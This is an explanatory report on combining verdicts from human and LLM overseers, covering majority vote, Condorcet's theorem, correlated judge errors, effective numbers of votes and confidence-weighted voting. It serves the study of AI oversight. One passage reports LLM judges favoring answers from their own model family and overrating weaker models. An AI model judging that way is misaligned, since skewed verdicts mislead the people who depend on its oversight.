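# Combining the judgments of overseers who disagree and differ in stated confidence

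## What has to be combined: verdicts, confidence and disagreement

When several people or AI models check the same piece of work, they often disagree, and somebody still has to accept the work or send it back. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns their separate judgments into one answer. Juries, medical boards and journal editors have long used such rules. The same problem now arises in supervising AI systems, where the work may be a computer program, an answer to a question or a research result, and some of the reviewers are AI models themselves. In this report, an overseer is any person or model that judges whether an AI system's output is acceptable. A panel is the set of overseers who judge the same output, and an LLM judge is an overseer that is a large language model.

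One reason to use more overseers is the volume of work to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year and human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic now has a team of AI agents review nearly every pull request (a proposed code change awaiting approval), though a person still decides whether to approve it. The share of pull requests that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

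Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Definitions differ in emphasis. As Bodkin and colleagues recount, Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making good use of scarce human attention, while Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does.

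Adding overseers also guards against the quirks of any single one. Developers who use LLM judges often put models from different companies on a panel, hoping that one model's biases will cancel another's. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine such models shared so many mistakes that they provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

Now take a code change that an AI has written. Overseer A calls it flawed and is 90% confident. Overseers B and C call it acceptable, and each is 60% confident. Here is what some common rules do with that:

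| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acceptable, two votes to one |
| Add up the confidence behind each verdict | Acceptable, 1.2 against 0.9 |
| Average the three probabilities of a flaw | Flawed, at about 57% |
| Follow the most confident overseer | Flawed |
| Let one objection block the change | Blocked |

All five rules are plausible, but three give one verdict and two give the other. Adding confidences and averaging probabilities give opposite verdicts despite looking similar, because only averaging counts the 40% chance of a flaw that B and C each leave open.

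### Verdicts and the numbers attached to them

A verdict is an overseer's yes-or-no judgment, here "flawed" or "acceptable". Stated confidence is the probability an overseer gives that their own verdict is right. The 90% and 60% can't be combined directly because they refer to opposite verdicts. B's 60% confidence in "acceptable" is a 40% probability of a flaw, so the three overseers put the probability of a flaw at 90%, 40% and 40%.

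Some rules instead use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p). A's 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.20. B's 40% means odds of 2 to 3, which gives about −0.41. An even chance gives zero. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. The scale also stretches out near certainty, so the step from 90% to 99% is slightly longer than the step from 50% to 90%.

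Sensitivity is the share of flawed outputs that an overseer flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that they pass. Doctors can measure both when a later laboratory test shows who was right. *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature* compared three radiologists who judged the same 604 lymph nodes in rectal cancer. Pathologists found 306 of the nodes malignant. The junior radiologist flagged 112 of those 306, a sensitivity of 37%, and cleared 251 of the 298 benign nodes, a specificity of 84%. Sensitivity and specificity were 55% and 71% for the mid-career radiologist, and 39% and 95% for the senior one.

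How likely a flag is to be right also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are flawed. Suppose an overseer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10 of every 100 code changes are flawed. The overseer flags 8 of the 10 flawed changes and 9 of the 90 acceptable ones, so more than half of the flags are false alarms. If 50 of every 100 changes are flawed, the same overseer flags 40 flawed changes and 5 acceptable ones, so 89% of the flags are right.

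Base rates can vary a lot within one company. Anthropic's reviewing agents report findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, compared with 31% of those with fewer than 50. A finding may be a minor bug, so these percentages are not base rates for serious flaws, but they suggest that a verdict of "flawed" is much less surprising for a large change than for a small one.

### Calibration and discrimination

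Stated confidence can mislead through poor calibration or poor discrimination, which are separate problems. Calibration is how closely an overseer's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well their confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that researchers often confuse the two.

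Suppose an overseer D always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. D is perfectly calibrated, but D's stated confidence is the same in every case, so the panel can't use it to tell which of D's verdicts are wrong.

Overseer E says 95% on half of the cases and is right on 75% of them. On the other half, E says 80% and is right on 55%. E is therefore overconfident by 20 points on the first half and 25 on the second. Overall, E is right 65% of the time, less often than D. Still, E's stated confidence provides information that D's does not, because E is right more often when saying 95% than when saying 80%.

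Recalibration replaces a stated confidence with the success rate observed at that confidence in the past, so a panel would read E's 95% as 75% and E's 80% as 55%. The panel could then rely more on E's confident verdicts, which are right more often than D's, and treat E's other verdicts as little better than a coin toss. Recalibration can't help in this way with D, because rescaling can correct the overall level of D's stated confidence but can't add differences between cases that D never expressed. Recalibration also requires a record of past cases with known answers, and it assumes that E will keep using the numbers in the same way.

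A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. D scores 0.50, which means no discrimination, and E scores about 0.61. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports 0.778 on multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model that was also overconfident. These scores depend on the difficulty of the task. Fleming and Lau point out that a person who is purely guessing cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, because the right ones are flukes. It is therefore hard to compare two overseers who worked on cases of different difficulty.

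Real people can look a lot like E. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read a debate between two AI systems, pick the statement they thought was true and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Their judgments were right 61.3% of the time overall. Judgments rated 85 or higher were right 75.0% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of the total. The ratings were too high as probabilities, but they still carried information about which judgments were right.

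Confidence was less informative among the LLM judges in the same work. Each panel consisted of three copies of one Anthropic model, which the researchers had primed with true or false beliefs. Outvoted judges had an average confidence of 81.5 when they were right and 78.7 when they were wrong. That gap is small to base a weighting rule on, although this artificial set-up may not be typical.

### Why overseers disagree

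A may know something that B and C do not, for example because A ran the code while B and C read only the diff, the list of changed lines. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a GPT-5 reviewer that could search the whole codebase and run programs caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the diff. Reading the diff alone is faster but often misses how a change interacts with the code around it. If A's confidence comes from a failing test, A can show the test to B and C, which may settle the disagreement without a vote.

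Overseers with identical evidence can still differ in skill. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) estimates that variation in skill can explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions when diagnosing pneumonia. Lack of skill can show up as random slips or as the same mistake on every case of a certain kind. More votes help with random slips, but systematic error is harder to correct. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) plan for the case where human judges are wrong on some small share of questions and nobody knows which.

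Overseers can also disagree because their standards differ. A may object to clumsy but working code that B and C would accept. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when it asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. As a check, it mixed in 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted years before, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written pull requests, though they rated them, on average, as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR concludes that some subjectivity enters at the last step. The maintainers may also have lacked evidence they needed, because they could not run the projects' usual automatic tests.

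Taste probably matters even more for chatbot answers than for code. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of AI answers. People's preferences diverged on over 30% of the examples. More than 75% of those disagreements came at least partly from things like the length or complexity of the answer, or a request vague enough to be read in more than one way.

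When overseers disagree about the same question, such as whether the code crashes on an empty file, at least one of them is wrong, and the error comes from differences in evidence or skill. But if A is judging style and B is judging function, both can be right, and the average of A's 90% and B's 60% doesn't answer either question.

The remedy depends on the source of the disagreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or removing annotators who fail to follow instructions, but rewriting the instructions where they leave the answer open. It treats subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's own values, as separate from both. These categories overlap in practice, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. A simple precaution is to collect a reason with each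 verdict. METR had its maintainers mark whether a rejected change failed to do its job, broke other code or only fell short on code quality. If A's reason is code quality, the panel has to agree on its standard before any formula for combining confidences can help.

### Estimating a probability and deciding what to do

Suppose the standard is settled and the panel estimates a 57% probability that the change is flawed. It must still decide whether to block, accept or investigate the change. The estimate is about the code, but the decision also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

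Trębacz and colleagues write the second task down for an automated reviewer that must choose whether to report a suspected bug. They want it to report findings for which this quantity is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As a hypothetical example, if a missed bug would waste ten hours later, checking a report takes one hour and a false alarm wastes another two, then reporting saves time on average whenever the probability of a flaw is above 25%. If the bug would waste only two hours, the threshold rises to 75%. A reviewer that puts the probability at 57% should report the bug in the first case but not in the second, although its belief about the code is the same in both.

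OpenAI faces both kinds of situation. For automated checks on a model still in training, Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible and accept false alarms. For a reviewer that comments on developers' work, they accept some missed bugs, because developers stop using a tool that keeps raising false alarms.

The two tasks are easy to confuse because overseers often do both before they report anything. In the lymph-node readings, the mid-career radiologist flagged 254 nodes and the senior one 135. The senior radiologist was more accurate overall, but the mid-career one caught 49 more malignant nodes. Some of that difference comes from skill, and some surely comes from the mid-career radiologist's greater readiness to call a node malignant when in doubt. Chan and colleagues estimate that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false diagnosis, and that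 less skilled radiologists sensibly compensate for their uncertainty by diagnosing pneumonia on weaker signs.

An overseer who dreads missing a flaw may call a change "flawed" even when they think it is probably fine. If the panel then applies its own cautious rule to such verdicts, it adjusts for the same risk twice. To avoid this, the panel can ask each overseer for the probability of a flaw and let whoever sets the rule decide how to weigh missed flaws against false alarms.

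## Majority vote and errors that overseers share

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, supports majority vote on questions with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that all voters are equally accurate, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. Under these assumptions, larger panels are right more often than smaller ones, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow.

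If three overseers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three can be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. For an odd panel of k overseers with accuracy p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(k, j) × p^j × (1−p)^(k−j) over every j above k/2, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j overseers out of k.

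| Accuracy of each overseer | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, work out how much two extra overseers add to a panel of odd size. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the existing panel splits by a single vote and both of them join the losing side. Sometimes that turns a wrong verdict into a right one, and sometimes it does the reverse. For a panel of 2m + 1 overseers, the net gain in accuracy is

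C(2m+1, m) × (p(1−p))^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

Going from one overseer to three at 70% accuracy adds 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, which raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. The last factor, 2p − 1, is negative when p is below one half, so if each overseer is usually wrong, adding more makes the majority vote less accurate, as in the bottom row of the table.

The 78% is an average over unanimous and divided panels, which deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose A, B and C are each right 70% of the time and half of all code changes are flawed. When they split two to one, the dissenting vote cancels one of the majority's votes, so the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single overseer. When all three agree, they are right 93% of the time.

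Under these assumptions, how likely the majority is to be right depends only on its margin, whatever the size of the panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after a vote of eight to six, exactly as often as two advisers who agree. Divided votes also become more common as a panel grows. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Disagreement on a large panel is therefore no sign of a problem. Too little disagreement can be a sign of shared errors, although easy questions also produce it.

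### What majority vote leaves out

Shteingart and colleagues prove that majority vote makes the fewest errors of any rule if the overseers are independent, equally accurate and right more than half the time, and if both answers are equally likely beforehand. Few real panels meet all these conditions.

Flawed changes are usually in the minority. Suppose 10% of changes are flawed and three independent overseers are each right 70% of the time, on flawed and acceptable changes alike. Their majority flags 78% of the flawed changes and 22% of the acceptable ones, so only 29% of the flagged changes are flawed. If all three vote "flawed", the probability of a flaw is 59%. Blocking a change only when all three object therefore produces the fewest errors in total on this codebase.

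When overseers differ in skill, majority vote can also be less accurate than the best of them. Suppose A, B and C are as accurate as they say, so A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is then right 79% of the time. Majority vote also gives a hunch the same weight as a near certainty, because it ignores how sure each overseer is about the case in hand.

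Majority vote counts every overseer's verdict equally, even though overseers tend to make different kinds of errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the official solutions. GLM-5.3 was right 96.7% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4%, but 87% of GLM-5.3's errors were wrong answers it accepted, compared with 44% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The accuracies may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts as the truth wherever they existed. Still, an "acceptable" from a strict judge is stronger evidence that an answer is right than one from a lenient judge.

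Majority vote remains a sensible default when there is no evidence that some panel members are more reliable than others. For example, if five newly hired reviewers have similar training, no track record and confidence ratings that nobody has checked, giving one of them extra weight would be a guess.

### Shared causes and misleading cases

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to satisfy. Overseers who discuss a case may talk each other into an error, but a secret ballot doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another still have common causes behind their votes, such as the same evidence, concepts and methods. For example, a code comment that describes a function wrongly can mislead three reviewers who work separately.

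Common causes of error make most overseers wrong on certain kinds of cases. Suppose 80% of code changes are ordinary, and each overseer judges 80% of those correctly. The other 20% contain a bug that the project's tests miss, and each overseer judges only 30% of those correctly. Overall, each overseer is right 70% of the time, as in the top row of the table. Suppose also that the overseers' errors are independent within each kind of change.

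A majority of nine is then right on 98% of the ordinary changes but only 10% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, not the 90% that Condorcet's theorem predicts for overseers who are each right 70% of the time. No panel gets above 81%, because each extra pair of overseers makes the majority more likely to be wrong about the misleading changes.

Applying the theorem to each kind of case separately usually doesn't rescue it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Errors are independent only if the kinds are narrow enough to capture everything that overseers have in common. But some of these narrow kinds will consist of misleading cases, on which the average overseer does worse than a coin toss.

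Overseers may miss most flawed outputs, and a majority vote among independent overseers who do so will catch even fewer than one of them would alone. The junior radiologist in the lymph-node readings caught 37% of the malignant nodes and cleared 84% of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Three independent readers with the same record would, by majority vote, catch only 31% of the malignant nodes and clear 93% of the benign ones, which would raise their overall accuracy to 62%. A panel that looks for rare or subtle flaws should therefore check its accuracy on flawed outputs alone before it relies on a majority.

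### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's correlated ones. To derive it, we score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. We write v for the variance of one score and r for the average correlation between the scores of two overseers. The value of r is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all overseers err on exactly the same cases.

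The share of wrong votes on a panel of k is the sum of the k scores divided by k. Its variance has k terms of size v, one for each overseer, and k(k−1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives

v × (1 + (k−1)r) / k

The same share among n independent votes would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

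For nine judges and r = 0.39, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 9/4.12, or about 2.2 votes. Three judges with the same correlation are worth 1.7 votes, five are worth 2.0 and a hundred are worth 2.5. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation is worth more than about 2.6 votes.

The same formula applies to the misleading code changes above. Mixing ordinary changes with misleading ones produces an error correlation of 0.19, so the nine overseers' votes count as 3.6 independent ones. In the running example, if the errors of B and C correlate at 0.39, their two votes against A count as about 1.4.

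The effective number of votes describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, so two panels with the same number can have majorities that are right at different rates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a model that predicts accuracy directly. In this model, the chance that a judge is right differs from case to case and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the correlation is high, this chance is near 0 or 1 in most cases, so the judges are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The model predicts that if overseers are each right 70% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.39, a majority vote of nine is right about 74% of the time, compared with 72% for a majority vote of three.

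Yang and colleagues tested the model on juries made of repeated answers from a single judge, sampled with some randomness so that they could differ. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to fool judges, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Five answers from a Qwen3 model are therefore worth hardly more than one vote, and five from a MiniMax model about 1.3 or 1.4. Predictions of the jury's accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 8 percentage points, while the corrected predictions were off by less than 1. However, the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes, which gave the corrected predictions an advantage.

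The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. Because the judge alone was right less than half the time, a majority vote of five would have lowered accuracy to 43% if the errors were independent. The actual rise was about eight of the 419 pairs, so repeated sampling probably changed almost nothing.

### Kohli's panel of nine LLM judges

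Repeated answers from one model are an extreme case of shared errors. Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Kohli used 1,000 items each from MNLI and three other datasets.

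On MNLI the average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. The judges were individually right between 64% and 72% of the time. To find out what independence would have brought, Kohli simulated judges who confused the labels as often as the real ones did but who erred separately. The simulation also let the error rates vary with how much the human annotators had disagreed, so that hard items were hard for every judge. It predicted an accuracy of about 94%, but the real panel reached only 72.0%. (The prediction is higher than the 90% in the table above partly because there were three labels, so wrong votes could split between two of them.)

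| Dataset and task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: how two sentences relate | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI: the same task, other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI: which explanation fits better | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench: which AI answer is better | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

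The best single judge was about as good as the panel on MNLI and clearly better on the other three datasets.

Unanimity was also much less reliable than it would be among independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. All nine were right on 290 items, compared with about 29 for nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, though some of the difference must come from items that were easy for everybody. Agreement was still informative, because the panel's accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one judge dissented. A panel that can check only some of its verdicts should therefore start with the divided ones.

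Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness made little difference to the effective number of votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

The company behind a model also made little difference. Judges from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. Anthropic's and Google's models had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Removing Google's model would have raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, presumably because it often voted with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when they were wrong. Removing any one of five other judges would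 also have raised accuracy, but by less.

Kohli then weighted each judge by its measured accuracy. This raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and made no difference on the other datasets. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates reliability without known answers, did slightly worse than a plain majority on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one.

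Kohli concludes that the problem is correlation among the judges and that no weighting scheme can solve it. That seems right about the gap between these judges and independent ones, but too strong about weighting. Weights proportional to accuracy can hardly change a vote among judges whose accuracies lie between 64% and 72%. And on SNLI, a scheme that gave the best judge all the weight would have gained 6.5 percentage points, although using it requires enough known answers to identify that judge.

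All four tasks ask for a choice among two or three labels, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ in code review or in judging open-ended answers. On three of the datasets, the answer counted as correct is just the most common human answer. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

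Kohli estimates that human panels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three language datasets, roughly twice as much as the LLM judges. The human estimate is rougher because Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pool of a hundred, as if the annotators were interchangeable, instead of following ten particular people across all the items. Ten colleagues who had trained together could share more errors than ten labels drawn at random. The comparison also favors people because the same pool supplied the labels and defined the right answers.

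More judges do not appear to help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models judge the same three language datasets and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by the same formula. They also show that the count depends on what the panel is for. At estimating how human opinion divides on each item, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels. This is more than two because a judge who picks a minority label still reveals something about the division of opinion, but it is low for 32 models. They project that doubling the panel to 64 would add about 0.1 or less.

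### How a panel can beat a large judge and lose to its best member

Two years earlier, a well-known result had suggested the opposite. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared a panel of three small models with GPT-4, then the usual choice for a single judge. The panel, made up of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, agreed with human judges better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

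The task was to decide whether an AI's answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The researchers measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

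The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets. But GPT-4 was a weak judge on this task, and every member of the panel also beat it on two of the datasets. Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used too much outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap. The panel scored slightly higher than its own best member on two datasets and slightly lower on the third.

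These figures are compatible with Kohli's, because how good a panel looks depends heavily on which single judge it is compared with. A panel tends to beat its average member, since some individual errors get outvoted. In Kohli's main experiment, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72.0%. But a panel may not beat its best member, because the others can outvote that member's correct verdicts, and when errors correlate strongly, the panel gains little elsewhere to make up for that loss.

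Verga and colleagues did find one case in which the panel clearly beat each of its members. They ranked chatbots by the judges' scores and compared the rankings with a public leaderboard based on human votes. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the leaderboard's, compared with 0.88 for the best single judges. The panel averaged scores on a five-point scale instead of counting votes, and a ranking averages over hundreds of prompts. Averaging over prompts does not remove a judge's favoritism towards certain chatbots, so it helps to have other judges who do not share it.

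*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a benchmark, repeats Kohli's pattern with models that answer questions themselves. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes doesn't identify which one.

If there are enough cases with known answers to identify the best judge, using that judge alone may be both more accurate and less expensive than using a panel. In Kohli's experiment, an Alibaba model was the best judge on MNLI and an Anthropic model was the best on SNLI, so a judge's record on one task may not carry over to another. When the judges can't be tested this way, a panel is an inexpensive way to reduce the risk of relying on a poor one.

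### Which differences between judges help

Models share errors for several reasons, one of which is their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on rating résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. This rate differs from the correlation r, which measures whether two judges err on the same cases. In yes-or-no judgments, two judges who are both wrong always agree, so r is the relevant measure.

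Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors when they come from the same company or have the same architecture. They also found that accurate models share more errors, even when different companies made them. As models improve, they may therefore become better individual judges but form less diverse panels.

Shared errors matter especially when one model judges another. If both give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, and models from their own company in particular. The judges underrated stronger models, since a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as wrong. In scalable oversight, the judge is often weaker than the model it judges, and adding judges that make the same errors would not help.

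Judges may also prefer the style of models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare pairs of answers. They looked at how different judges treated the same family's answers, to avoid mistaking quality for favoritism. Every family's judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A different choice of judges changed the winner in 18.5% of the comparisons, relative to a panel that balanced the families. The models are several generations old, so the exact figures may no longer hold. The obvious precaution is to keep the family that wrote the code from holding a majority on the panel that reviews it.

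Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared several ways of making judges differ. They asked their ten models to rate about 500 sentences for toxicity and another 500 for how positive or negative they sounded. They varied the rating scale and the length of the instructions. They measured each judge's bias as the average difference between its ratings and those of human raters, then averaged the ratings of three judges at a time.

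| What differs among the three judges | Reduction in bias, sentiment | Reduction in bias, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with prompt and scale free to vary | 37% | 35% |
| Model only | 28% | 19% |

Varying only the prompt or only the scale generally helped less. For toxicity, varying the scale gave a 25% reduction, almost entirely by diluting the effect of one badly chosen scale that ran from −3 to 3. Without that scale, the reduction was under 5%. Using more than three judges brought little further benefit.

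These results look more encouraging than Kohli's because they measure a different quantity, the panel's average bias over hundreds of sentences. Some models rate everything a little too high and others a little too low, and these tendencies cancel in an average. A panel can have almost no average bias and still misjudge individual cases, which matters when it has to decide whether a particular code change is flawed.

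Choosing judges for how they complement each other can also help with individual cases, at least a little. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and of seven among their 32 judges, on the three language datasets and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The panel made up of the most accurate individual judges was never the best. Replacing at most two of its members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. The replaced judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy but largely repeated one another's votes. Their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gains were measured on the same items used to choose the panels, so they would probably be smaller on new items.

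A panel is worth more votes when its judges err differently. Using the formula for effective votes, Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their worth from 2.2 votes to 3.5, while adding judges at the old correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Nobody has yet shown how to halve the correlation, and Kohli leaves open whether specialist training, models with different architectures or panels that mix people with models would work.

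## Weighting votes by stated confidence

A panel can do better than a majority vote if its overseers know how likely they are to be right about each case, because it can then give more weight to the verdicts they are more confident in. If the overseers are calibrated and err independently, Bayes' theorem determines how much weight each verdict should get.

### Deriving the weights

Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply to odds. After an overseer reports, the odds that a change is flawed are the earlier odds multiplied by the report's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the change is flawed than if it is acceptable.

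Suppose half of all code changes are flawed, so the odds of a flaw are 1 to 1 before anyone reports. A then votes "flawed" with confidence c. Because A is calibrated, a fraction c of the changes that get this report are flawed, and the odds become c/(1−c). The odds started at 1, so the likelihood ratio of A's report is also c/(1−c). For a vote of "acceptable" with the same confidence, the ratio is (1−c)/c.

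Likelihood ratios from independent overseers multiply. In the running example, A's vote multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while B's and C's votes each divide them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The result is

9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so the panel should call the change flawed, against the majority.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

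w = log(c/(1−c))

The panel adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. A's vote weighs 2.20, and B's and C's weigh 0.41 each. The difference is 1.39 in favor of "flawed", which is the logarithm of 4. A vote at 50% confidence has zero weight because it is as likely to be wrong as right.

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) showed that no other rule is right more often if votes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. In their version of the rule, c is a voter's overall accuracy. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, one of the strong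 members alone 90.0%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. The three weaker members have a combined weight of 1.22, less than that of one strong member, so they decide the outcome only when the two strong members disagree.

Weighting votes by confidence in each case can improve on weighting them by overall accuracy, because the same overseer may be sure of one verdict and unsure of the next. Suppose three independent overseers are each right 75% of the time. On half of the cases, a different half for each overseer, they are 95% confident and right 95% of the time. On the rest, they are 55% confident and right 55% of the time. Weighting by overall accuracy would give them equal votes, and the majority would be right 84% of the time. Weighting by confidence in each case raises this to 91%.

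On a panel of three, the weights change the verdict only when a lone dissenter outweighs the other two together. B and C would outvote A if each were more than 75% confident, since two votes at 75% multiply the odds by 3 × 3 = 9, the same as A's vote at 90%. If those who disagreed with A were each 60% confident, it would take six of them to outvote A.

### How much miscalibration the rule tolerates

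A's stated 90% may be too high. B's and C's votes together divide the odds that the change is flawed by 2.25, so A's vote outweighs theirs if A is right more than 69% of the time when stating 90%. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were right 75% of the time. If A were also right 75% of the time, the panel would still call the change flawed, but with a probability of 57% instead of 80%.

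Overconfidence may not change the verdict if all overseers share it equally. If all three state log-odds that are twice as large as they should be, halving every weight lowers the probability of a flaw to 67% but doesn't change which side has more weight. Overconfidence can change the verdict when some overseers exaggerate more than others.

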